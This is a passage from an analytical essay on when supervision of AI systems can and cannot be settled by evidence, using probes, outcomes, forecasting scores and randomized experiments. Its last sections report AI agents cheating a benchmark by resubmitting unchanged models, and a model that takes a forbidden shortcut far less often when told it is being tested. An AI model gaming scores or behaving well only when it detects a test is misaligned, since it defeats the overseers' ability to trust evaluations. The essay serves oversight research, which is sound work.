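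The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another reply, which resembles Kyle Stanford's point about recurrent ties. On this view, a theory is in doubt if it always has some empirically equivalent rival, even if the rival is different each time. This can easily happen under supervision. By the time a hospital has outcomes for one combination, its doctors may be prescribing a newer drug for which it has no outcomes.

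The philosopher of science John Earman describes cases that better instruments could not settle. General relativity permits universes that differ in their overall shape, and in some of these cases no observer could find out which universe they were in, even by living forever. An observer can receive signals only from events inside their light cone, the region from which something travelling no faster than light could reach them, and the evidence inside it would be the same in both universes. Laudan and Leplin's argument about indirect support could still apply if physicists found a well-supported general theory that allowed only one of the shapes.

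Earman's other example replaces the gravitational force in Newton's mechanics with curvature in spacetime. He suggests that a few such cases are enough to raise the worry that there are many more we have simply failed to imagine, though he leaves open how far the problem extends. Most philosophers of science are unpersuaded, because the convincing examples all come from one highly mathematical area of science. Their caution seems right for the questions an overseer asks, since no law of physics prevents us from observing, for example, what happens to a patient who takes two drugs.

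### How the past becomes unknowable

So far the changes have been from permanent to transient. Historical sciences such as geology and palaeontology give reason to expect the opposite change too, because evidence about the past can disappear.

*Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* (Cleland 2002) defends historical scientists against the charge that their work is inferior to experiment. Cleland argues from the fact that events tend to leave many more traces than anyone needs to infer them. A breaking window scatters many pieces of glass, and a few are enough to show that it broke. Historical scientists look for a "smoking gun", a trace that clearly favours one explanation over its rivals. A famous example is the layer of iridium in rocks from the end of the dinosaurs' age, which points to an asteroid impact because iridium is rare in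 the earth's crust and more common in asteroids.

Derek Turner is less optimistic. He argues that natural processes destroy a lot of information about the past, and that nobody can go back and intervene to recover it. In *Historical geology* (Turner 2013), he grants that Cleland's description fits much of the field, but says that other important historical research does not involve searching for a smoking gun.

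Which of them is right about a given question depends on how many useful traces there were and how they disappear. Suppose an event left 100 traces that would each distinguish two explanations, and each has a 5% chance of surviving. If they survive or perish independently, the probability that at least one remains is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%.

If 100 traces each have an independent 0.1% chance of surviving, the probability that at least one survives is about 10%. If all 100 lie in one layer of rock that has a 5% chance of escaping erosion, the probability is 5%, however many traces the layer holds. The traces must also bear on the right question. Glass on the floor shows that the window broke, but it may not show whether a ball or a stone broke it.

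A tie about a past event becomes permanent when the last trace that could distinguish the hypotheses is gone. A tie that only an intervention could break becomes permanent when that intervention is no longer possible. For example, once every patient on a ward has taken a drug, doctors can no longer compare them with similar patients on the ward who have not.

People can easily declare too early that the last trace is gone. Dinosaur colour was a standard example of lost information until around 2010. Palaeontologists then inferred the colours of some feathered species from microscopic pigment structures that had survived in their fossils but that nobody had known how to interpret.

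Traces can also disappear because people look after their data badly. Currie (2020), in *Stepping Forwards by Looking Back*, argues that the debate has focused too much on what geological time destroys and too little on how scientists generate, curate and manage data. There are examples in modern physics too, such as Albert Michelson's measurement of the speed of light between mountain peaks in California in the 1920s, where neglected seismic activity left the distance between the peaks uncertain. Physicists can no longer measure that distance as it was then, though they can measure the speed of light again.

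### Both changes in supervision

Mathematics has an example of a tie that became transient. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges. The proof was long and relied on extensive computer calculations, and after years of work the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all of it. Either the proof was sound or it contained an error of a kind the referees would miss, and more reports from similar referees would have done little to distinguish these hypotheses. Hales and a team then rewrote the proof so that a computer could check every step, and finished in 2014. The computer check added a new evidence channel but did not change whether the conjecture was true.

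A transient tie can become permanent through neglect. Suppose a reviewer rejects an answer about two drugs that omits an interaction and is also long and badly organised, but records only the word "reject". That afternoon, the reviewer can still say which fault led to the rejection. Two years later the reviewer has forgotten, and the label is equally probable under both explanations. The overseer can still show the reviewer new answers that have only one of the faults, which would reveal how the reviewer judges now. But that settles the old case only if the reviewer's habits have not changed, and they may have changed with experience. A one-line note of the reason, written at the time, would have kept the tie transient.

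A model's past decisions are easier to investigate if someone has kept the exact model, its input and its settings, because an overseer can run it again with part of the input removed. If the developer has deleted that version, the overseer is in much the same position as with the forgetful reviewer.

### Is a model's internal state a new instrument?

A model produces activations as well as answers. Activations are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output, and interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent. Two students that give identical answers may compute them in different ways, so activations are a new evidence channel that could in principle distinguish a student that answers truthfully from one that predicts what the reviewer will approve.

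Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that what someone can discover about a model depends on how they can interact with it. Their analogy is two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but a magnet does. This is close to Laudan and Leplin's view of the observable. But Joshi and colleagues add that interpretability has no true labels for the concepts inside a model. When researchers turn to the activations, supervision comes back in how they choose methods and data and how they interpret the results.

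One can see the difficulty with a probe, a simple classifier that someone trains to read a property from the activations. Let t be 1 if an answer is true and 0 if it is false, and let r be 1 if the reviewer would approve it and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model represents both, and the probe computes

a·t + (1 − a)·r

for some number a. On every answer that the reviewer judges correctly, t and r are equal, so the probe gives the right result whatever a is. On a false answer that the reviewer would approve, it gives 1 − a, which could be anything. Training the probe on answers that the reviewer judges correctly therefore reproduces the original tie inside the instrument meant to break it. If the training labels include the reviewer's mistakes, they favour a = 0, a probe that reads only approval.

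Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem for a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method cannot recover them separately. It needs pairs in which one changes without the other. Truth and approval differ where the reviewer is wrong, and somebody has to identify those cases without relying on the reviewer.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but the model may not use it. If altering the activations changes the model's answers, that is evidence that they affect the answers. But Joshi and colleagues warn that the alteration may affect several concepts at once, and that other parts of the model may be able to produce the same behaviour. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence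 supported. They judged the strength of a claim partly by verbs such as "encodes", which researchers may use loosely, so the figure is better evidence of unclear wording than of false findings.

A modest number of verified answers could make a probe useful. Suppose an overseer checks 40 answers that the reviewer misjudged, finds that 20 are true and 20 are false, and keeps them out of the probe's training data. If the probe classifies 18 of each 20 correctly, it is about nine times as likely to read "false" on a false answer as on a true one. When the reviewer would approve a new answer whether it was true or false, the approval doesn't change the odds that the answer is false, but a "false" reading multiplies them by about nine. This assumes that the new answer resembles the 40, and Joshi and colleagues cite several studies in which probes failed on data unlike their training data.

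Even a perfect probe can detect only what the student model represents. If nothing in the student's training carried information about a drug interaction, its activations will not reveal whether the interaction exists. The probe may still show that the student is reporting its honest best guess. That would settle which rule the student follows, but not whether the patient can take the two drugs together.

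## Which questions does time settle?

A hospital can wait to see whether a particular patient falls ill after taking two drugs. Suppose the student predicts that the patient will have no bleeding in the next thirty days, and the reviewer approves this answer. A month later, the hospital's records provide a label for the answer that does not depend on the reviewer's opinion. This label is delayed ground truth, because it comes from what happens after the student has answered.

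Labels from outcomes can distinguish answering correctly from answering as the reviewer would. Training a probe to do this required someone to know in advance where the reviewer is wrong, but using outcomes does not. Outcomes can also show whether the student has outperformed its supervisor, and Li and Cai proved that unlabelled data cannot show this in general. An overseer records the judgments of both student and supervisor, then scores them once the outcomes are known.

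### Scoring a probability

The future is uncertain, so a student should state a probability rather than a flat yes or no. A scoring rule turns that probability and the eventual outcome into a number. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they actually believe, and strictly proper if stating anything else gives a worse one. A common example is the Brier score, (r − y)², where r is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. For a forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance, the expected scores are

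stating 70%: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

stating 90%: 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

If the true probability is p and the forecaster states r, the expected score is (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and the second comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that always saying 50% scores exactly 0.25, a useful benchmark.

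The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper, and it punishes confident mistakes more heavily. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that counting correct calls is not strictly proper. Forecasts of 51% and 99% both count as "yes", so a forecaster gains nothing by distinguishing them.

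### Training on what happened

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used outcomes to train Qwen3-32B, a general language model from Alibaba. They froze a collection of news articles at a past date, generated a yes-or-no question about an event that would resolve later, and showed the model only articles published by that date. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later news and judged what had happened. This "resolver" never saw Qwen's forecasts, and its weights stayed fixed.

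For each of 5,120 training questions, the student reasoned to a probability four times. The reward for each attempt was its log score, and training made the attempts that beat the average of the four more likely. The training forecasts were dated from July 2024 to January 2025, and the test forecasts from February 2025 onwards. One test set had 500 questions generated in the same way, and the other had 293 questions written by people on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between a model's forecast probabilities and how often the events happen.

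| Forecaster | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Median of seven untrained forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

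The trained model beat a model seven times its size, but it had forecast poorly before training. Its Brier score on the Metaculus questions was then hardly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, and its log score of −0.721 was worse than the −0.693 from the same constant forecast. Part of the gain may come from learning how often such questions resolve "yes". If a quarter of them did, always saying 25% would give a Brier score of 0.188. None of the baselines was a constant forecast of this kind. The fall in calibration error would also be consistent with this explanation.

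All the authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose platform generated the questions, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They have released the data and the model weights for others to check. Lee and colleagues wrote in 2025 that reinforcement learning had improved forecasting, but the two training studies they cited were also by Turtel and co-authors.

Independent evidence supports a broader claim, that AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people. In spring 2026, Metaculus matched a team of ten leading bots against ten professional forecasters on 99 questions that nobody could yet answer, and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The professionals finished 1.25 points per question ahead, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.37 behind to 4.87 ahead. A year earlier, their lead had been about 20 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports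 a lead of only 0.26 points in the following tournament. The professionals' lead was not statistically significant in either 2026 tournament.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison is between constantly improving systems and human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. The institute acknowledges this weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

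An AI also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time that September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with a company that enters such contests, compares recent tournament results to exhibition matches. The strongest systems combine searches and several models, and some add fine-tuning, so their success does not show how much training on outcomes contributes. But the dispute over these results is about baselines and sample sizes, so more resolved questions can settle it without anyone judging whose reasoning was better.

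### Outcomes that nobody sees

We observe outcomes only for the option that somebody chose. Suppose a judge decides whether to release each of 1,000 defendants on bail, and releases 600. Of those, 90 (15%) miss their court date. Nobody learns what the 400 in jail would have done. Perhaps 15% of them would have missed their date too, or 60% would have, because the judge noticed something in the courtroom that is missing from the written record. Both hypotheses give the 600 observed outcomes the same probability.

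Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, because the decision selects which cases get a label. If outcomes after release are the only evidence, the tie is permanent, because ten more years of records would still cover only defendants whom the judge chose to release. A model trained on those records might recommend releasing people like those in jail, which would be reckless under one of the two hypotheses. Releasing some defendants at random would break the tie.

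The same gap arises when a hospital acts only on the AI answers that reviewers approve. Under account A of the drug reviewer, a third of the answers are right, and the reviewer approves 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Two thirds of the approved answers then turn out right, and 11% of the rejected ones would too if the hospital acted on them. If half of the rejected answers were right instead, the approval rate and the outcomes for approved answers would be the same, but the reviewer would be rejecting 53% of all right answers rather than 20%.

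So waiting reveals wrong answers that the reviewer approved, but not right answers that the reviewer rejected. This is a problem when the student is more capable than the supervisor, because such a student is useful for the right answers that the supervisor fails to recognise.

We can still ask a forecaster about the option nobody chose, but the answer is harder to score. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes conditional questions from causal ones. A conditional question might ask whether a weak economy in 2027 is more likely given a Democratic victory in 2026. The answer may be yes only because a bad economy helps the Democrats win and then persists. The causal question is whether their winning would harm the economy, and answering it requires knowing what would have happened if they had lost.

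Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are studying causal forecasting with Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on Civilization. They can reload a saved game, change exactly one thing and play on, so they see both outcomes. This makes the underdetermination transient inside the game. Applying the result to real policies requires assuming that forecasters' skill at causal questions, relative to their skill at ordinary ones, is similar in both settings.

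### Forecasts that change what happens

Lee and colleagues list self-fulfilling predictions among the problems that event forecasting will have to deal with. Suppose that depositors read an AI system's forecasts of which banks will fail. If it gives a certain bank at least a 50% chance of failing, they withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. If it gives a lower figure, they stay and the bank fails 5% of the time. The system can state either 99% or 5% and be perfectly calibrated. The expected Brier scores are

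stating 99%: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099

stating 5%: 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.

A system trained on its Brier score in this setting would learn to predict the failure. The score is proper only if the forecast doesn't affect the event's probability, which isn't true here.

Acting on a forecast can also make it look wrong. If a model correctly predicts that a patient is likely to bleed, and the doctor changes the dose so that the patient stays well, the prediction counts as a mistake.

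What would have happened to a particular bank or patient without the forecast is permanently underdetermined, because only one version of events takes place. For banks in general, the underdetermination is transient if the overseer keeps some forecasts sealed until the event is over, though nobody can use those forecasts in the meantime. Turtel and colleagues avoided the problem because they used past events, which the student's forecasts could not affect.

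### Mistakes about what happened

A person or a system has to decide what the outcome was. Paleka and colleagues cite one automated system that resolved questions by searching the web and got 1–5% of them wrong. They also note that the betting platform Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially.

If a resolver reverses a fraction η of outcomes at random, it will report that an event with true probability p happened with probability

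η + (1 − 2η)p.

With η = 0.05 and p = 0.99, this is 0.941. A student that scores well on those labels will therefore predict 94% when it should predict 99%. The student could now be learning either to predict what will happen or to predict what the resolver will report. This is the earlier tie between truth and approval, with a better-informed supervisor. Random errors make the tie slower to break but not permanent, because an overseer who knows the error rate can correct for them.

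Consistent errors are worse than random ones. Turtel and colleagues argue that their resolver's mistakes add noise but give the student no way to influence its own reward, because the resolver never sees the student's output. But the student can still learn a mistake that the resolver makes every time. Suppose the resolver treats every announced merger as a completed one. The student will learn to predict announcements, and more news questions labelled by that resolver will never reveal the mistake. Company filings would reveal it, so the underdetermination is permanent only if nobody checks a source other than the resolver.

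### Answers that leak backwards

Waiting for events is slow, so researchers usually use backtests, in which they ask a model about past events while withholding later information. A model could then score well either because it can forecast or because it had some access to the answers.

Paleka and colleagues show how easily a question's inclusion in a test can reveal its answer. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a 2025 test includes the question because its answer is now known. A model with this information can rule out "yes", since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another were trivial for a similar reason.

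Search results can also reflect later events, even when restricted to earlier dates. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became world-famous only with the pandemic. They also trained a small classifier on questions that another team had generated from news articles. Without seeing any news, it picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, apparently from the way the questions were written.

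*Future-as-Label* guards against some of this by freezing its news collection and generating questions only from articles published before the cutoff. It also relies on the claim that all its training events happened after the model's knowledge cutoff. Paleka and colleagues warn that such cutoffs are not guarantees, and that only a model's release date strictly limits what it could have read. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, after the last training forecast and the first test forecast. If the model had read about some of the training events, rewarding correct forecasts would partly have rewarded recall. This need not explain much of the improvement, but the result would be more convincing if it were repeated using only events after the release date.

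The underdetermination between skill and leakage is transient, because the overseer can ask about events that have not happened yet, as Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute do, and wait for the outcomes.

### What waiting costs

Even after events resolve, each one says little about who forecasts better. Suppose that one forecaster gives every event in some class a probability of 70% and another gives it 60%, and that 70% of the events happen. Each event that happens multiplies the odds in favour of the better forecaster by 0.7/0.6, or 1.17, and each one that doesn't multiplies them by 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The average gain per event, in the logarithm of the odds, is

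0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.0216.

If a forecaster's yes-or-no calls are right 70% of the time, it takes about 213 resolved events on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 that the rate is 70% rather than 60%. At that point the log-likelihood ratio totals ln 100, or about 4.6. If the resolver reverses 5% of outcomes, the number of events rises to 267. With no reversals, telling 62% from 60% would take about 5,500.

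How long this takes also depends on how soon each case resolves. If r cases begin each week and each takes h weeks, the 213th outcome arrives after about

h + 213/r weeks.

A hospital with ten suitable patients a week and a six-month wait for each outcome needs 47 weeks to settle the question, with 21 weeks to recruit enough patients and 26 to wait for the last outcome. About 470 patients will have started treatment by then. If the harm takes ten years to appear, the hospital needs 541 weeks, and about 5,400 patients will have started treatment. Adding more hospitals shortens only the recruitment time.

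The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Paleka and colleagues imagine a model in September 2024 forecasting American politics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election, so a model that bets on one candidate has a fair chance of outscoring a model that gives honest probabilities. By the formula that Kohli used for panels of judges, if the average correlation between cases is 0.01, even an unlimited number of them can't provide more information than 100 independent cases. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods. An overseer who forecasts live must therefore wait for another election, even if the last one settled many questions.

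The tournament between bots and professionals gives a real case. The professionals' lead of 1.25 points came with a margin of error of 3.62 points on 99 questions. Margins shrink with the square root of the sample, so shrinking this one to 1.25 would take about

99 × (3.62/1.25)² ≈ 830

shared questions, or more than eight such tournaments. At three a year, that is nearly three years, by which time the bots' makers will have replaced most of them. The tie is transient, but the answer may describe systems that nobody uses any more.

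Some answers arrive too late for the decision at hand. A doctor who has to prescribe today cannot use an outcome that is ten years away, so the tie is effectively permanent for that decision, although the outcome may help later patients. An overseer who can't wait could trust a forecaster's long-range judgments because its short-range ones were good, but there is little evidence that short-range skill extends to long-range questions. Turtel and colleagues used horizons of days to weeks, and Astral Codex Ten mentions just one study of twenty-five-year forecasts, all made by people. Skill in one subject may not carry over to another either. According to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress year after year, despite their good records elsewhere.

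Another way to avoid the wait is to score forecasts against other forecasts. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compare how a model revises its probability after a news article with how the Metaculus crowd revised its own. They argue that the final outcome is a poor label for a forecast made before the question resolves, because giving an unlikely event a low probability may have been right even if the event then happened.

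That is true of any single event, but averaged over many events, a proper scoring rule still gives its best score to the right midway belief. The objection is therefore to the noise in outcomes, which averaging over more cases reduces. The crowd's forecast is less noisy and available at once, but it is the judgment of a fallible supervisor. A student trained on it would learn to predict the crowd, including its mistakes, and the overseer would have to wait for the outcomes to find out what the mistakes were.

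## Which questions can an experiment settle?

Recorded outcomes come from choices that somebody made for a reason, and that reason may also explain the outcome. The judge in the bail example may have jailed 400 people because of something in their manner, so we cannot tell from the records of those released how the others would have behaved. An experimenter makes the choice by a method unrelated to the people concerned, such as tossing a coin. This can distinguish between hypotheses that would fit the observations equally well however many we collected.

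### Choosing an assistant and drawing one by lot

A hospital offers an AI assistant to reviewers who check answers about drugs, and half of them choose to use it. To test whether it helps, a pharmacologist gives each reviewer one answer she knows is wrong. The error is caught by 70% of the reviewers who use the assistant and 50% of those who don't. There are at least two possible explanations for this difference.

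- The assistant helps. Reviewers are all alike, and each has a 50% chance of catching an error without it and 70% with it.
- The assistant does nothing, but careful reviewers like it. Half the reviewers are careful and catch 80% of errors with or without it, and the other half catch 40%. Three quarters of the careful reviewers choose the assistant, as do one quarter of the rest.

Under the second explanation, three quarters of the people using the assistant are careful, so as a group they catch

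(0.75)(0.8) + (0.25)(0.4) = 70%.

Only a quarter of the non-users are careful, which gives 50%. Results from ten thousand more reviewers who choose for themselves would not change the odds between the two explanations. But if the hospital assigns each reviewer to a group by coin toss, about half of each group will be careful, and the explanations predict different results.

| Share of errors caught | If the assistant helps | If careful reviewers prefer it |
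|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who chose the assistant | 70% | 70% |
| Reviewers who chose to work without it | 50% | 50% |
| Reviewers who got the assistant by lot | 70% | 60% |
| Reviewers who got no assistant by lot | 50% | 60% |

If the assistant really helps, it takes about 220 reviewers on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favour of that explanation.

The hospital could also have measured how careful its reviewers are and compared careful users with careful non-users, but someone would first have had to think of carefulness. Assigning the assistant by coin toss balances the groups, on average, even for traits that nobody has thought of, so it protects against one sort of unconceived alternative. It doesn't protect against changes after the toss, since reviewers who know they have the assistant may try harder or relax.

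Even a perfect experiment can't settle how often the assistant helps a reviewer and how often it does harm. If the catch rate is 50% without the assistant and 70% with it, the assistant might turn a miss into a catch in 20% of all reviews and do no harm, or it might turn a miss into a catch in 50% and a catch into a miss in 30%. A reviewer can judge a particular answer for the first time only once, so nobody can observe the result both with and without the assistant for the same review.

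### A trial too small for its question

Many people worry that language models will help novices make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

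The main outcome was completing the three core tasks of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with AI access (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three.

These counts hardly distinguish "AI access makes no difference" from "AI access doubles the odds of finishing". If we give each hypothesis the base rate that best fits the counts, the counts are about 2.4 times as probable under the first as under the second. Someone who considered only these two hypotheses and began with even odds would end at about 70% for no difference.

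The trial was too small because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have required about 75 people per group. At the rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, a 90% chance would require roughly 440 people per group.

They also pooled the results of all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from a reduction of about a quarter to a large increase. Under their model, the probability that AI access helps is 85.5%, so the pooled results point weakly in the opposite direction from the main outcome. A larger trial could resolve this disagreement.

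Comparisons within the AI group are not a reliable way to find the answer, because the random draw decided only who had access to the models, and participants chose how much to use them. Those who used them more were not clearly more successful at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple link between the amount of use and success. But if people who were stuck asked more questions, the heavier users would tend to be those having more difficulty, and this could hide a real benefit.

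### Which assumption did the trial refute?

Language models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory biology, so the small difference between the groups was a surprise. Forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. Duhem's problem applies here too, because that expectation rested on several assumptions. It assumed that the written tests measured what laboratory work requires, and that novices could get good advice from the models and recognise bad advice.

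Hong and colleagues suspect that the tests overstate how useful the models are to untrained people, and that the trial may understate what more practised novices could do. There is some evidence for the first explanation. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that watching a technique conveys something that text does not, and the models often produced wrong genetic sequences in the cloning task. There is also some evidence for the second, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving a random half of the AI users much longer training in how to use the models.

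A trial of any size could not test the feared outcome directly, because having novices make a dangerous virus would itself be dangerous. The participants instead made an adeno-associated virus, a type that gene therapists use to carry genes into cells. The organisers also supplied the laboratory and materials, and split the work into separate tasks. Applying the result to a real attempt requires assuming that AI help matters about as much there as it did in the trial.

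Doctors face a similar restriction with the two drugs. They are not allowed to assign patients to a combination they have good reason to think is harmful. They could perhaps withdraw one drug from a random half of the patients already taking both. This would test whether the combination causes bleeding in people who have tolerated it so far, and these people may be the least likely to bleed. Other experiments are impossible because the event happens only once, as with the first deployment of a new kind of system.

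### Planting errors to test the supervisor

The pharmacologist's wrong answers are an example of a general way to measure supervision. Researchers prepare items whose true answers they know, hide those answers from the supervisor, and count how often the supervisor gets the items right. The gold answers in the earlier example came from the reviewers' ordinary work, so someone had to find out which were correct. Planting errors takes much less work when the truth is hard to establish, because the researchers already know which answers are wrong.

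*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) used the method to test whether language models can judge plans for machine-learning experiments. Language models took an experiment from each of a set of papers that major conferences had singled out for presentation and turned it into a proposal of about 1,000 words. They then made a second version with one methodological flaw, typically changing only 2% of the text. In about a fifth of the pairs, the flaw was a confounded comparison like the hospital's, where a second factor changes along with the one under study.

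The supervisor, another language model, saw both versions and had to choose the sounder one. It got credit only if it chose correctly in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9% on the 1,858 pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43%, although it was right about 66% of the time when each order was scored separately. Models often identified the relevant issue but excused it, for instance because the flawed version followed common practice or disclosed its procedure in more detail.

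Even here, the right answers depend partly on fallible judges. Models wrote the flaws and checked them. People with graduate training in the field then reviewed a sample, and their verdicts implied that about 86% of the pairs contained a real and consequential flaw. The remaining 14% have no clear right answer. If Opus 5 was marked wrong on all of those, it scored about 91% on the other 86%. If it was marked right on all of them, it scored about 74%. The first figure may be closer, since the reviewers rejected far more of the pairs that strong models got wrong.

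### From planted errors to real ones

An overseer wants to know how often the supervisor misses errors that nobody has planted. Ebadian and colleagues regard their figures as optimistic for this purpose, because a real proposal may have several interacting weaknesses and comes without a corrected version beside it. When models rated each proposal separately, Opus 5 ranked the original above the flawed version for only 68.8% of a sample of 1,000 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The flaws were the same, yet a model's success on a pair in one format was only weakly related to its success in the other. (One choice pulls the other way. They removed pairs that some models had found easy, so the score on all planted flaws would be higher.)

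Telling the models that one version contained a flaw improved their accuracy on the hard pairs. A reviewer who expects a planted flaw will also read more carefully than one at the end of an ordinary shift, so a study of supervision should not reveal that flaws have been planted or where they are.

The harder assumption is that the planted errors resemble the real ones. Suppose that a reviewer catches 80% of planted errors. Among real errors, 60% are of familiar kinds, which the reviewer catches equally often, but 40% are of a kind that nobody has recognised, and the reviewer catches only 10% of those. The true detection rate is then

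(0.6)(0.8) + (0.4)(0.1) = 52%.

The planted study would give 80% however many items it used, because nobody can plant an error of a kind they have not thought of. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) fear these errors most. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that research by AI systems could contain systematic mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice, leaving everyone wrongly confident that a model is safe.

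Researchers can partly test the assumption. They can compare the catch rate for planted errors with the rate for real errors later exposed by corrections and retractions. If the two agree, the planted errors are a fair guide to errors that somebody eventually finds. Researchers can also give the supervisor increasingly capable systems to oversee and look for a trend. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier such work on four games, in which every method of oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. A catch rate measured on today's model is therefore probably too high for its successor, but researchers can only extrapolate to estimate by how much.

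### What the automated researchers improved

Some experiments measure what each proposal does to a model instead of asking a supervisor to judge it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents at a time worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, and each method had about half an hour to train a small open model.

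For each fault, the score came from three to five public benchmarks. On each one, they calculated

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. They combined these shares by a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, so a method could not succeed by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the rest. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

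Scores rose for all ten faults. The leading methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In a further test with Petri, a tool that stages scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better in almost every comparison. Nobody had used Petri to choose the methods, so its results are better evidence than the scores the agents were trying to raise.

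The comparison with people is weaker. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which 28 safety researchers had proposed ideas. But the researchers had up to eight hours and could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores rewards luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high on average. Some agents tried to exploit this by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a better score. This accounted for 26 of the 39 attempts, out of 1,601, in which Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating. The model that confirmed the cheating was also Opus 4.8, so it may have missed tricks that the agents did not recognise as cheating either.

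In another run, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 and brought its Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This time Petri was both the target and the measure, so the run had no held-out test.

The experiments are good evidence that these methods cause higher scores, but they do not settle whether the models became more honest. Chen and colleagues call their evaluations proxies for behaviour in deployment, and they did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which better describes what they measured.

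### Models that recognise the test

A model that has become honest and a model that is honest whenever it detects a test will get the same score on any test that both detect, so adding more tests of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

An experimenter can vary the signs that a model is being tested and leave everything else alone. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this in an environment that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the line made little difference (57% and 53%). The work covers a single environment and peralice calls it tentative, but only the added line changed, so the fall is hard to attribute to anything else.

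Even the 34% may underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats in real use. If it already suspected a test in half the runs without the line, and cheated in only 7% of those, it must have cheated in 61% of the remaining runs.

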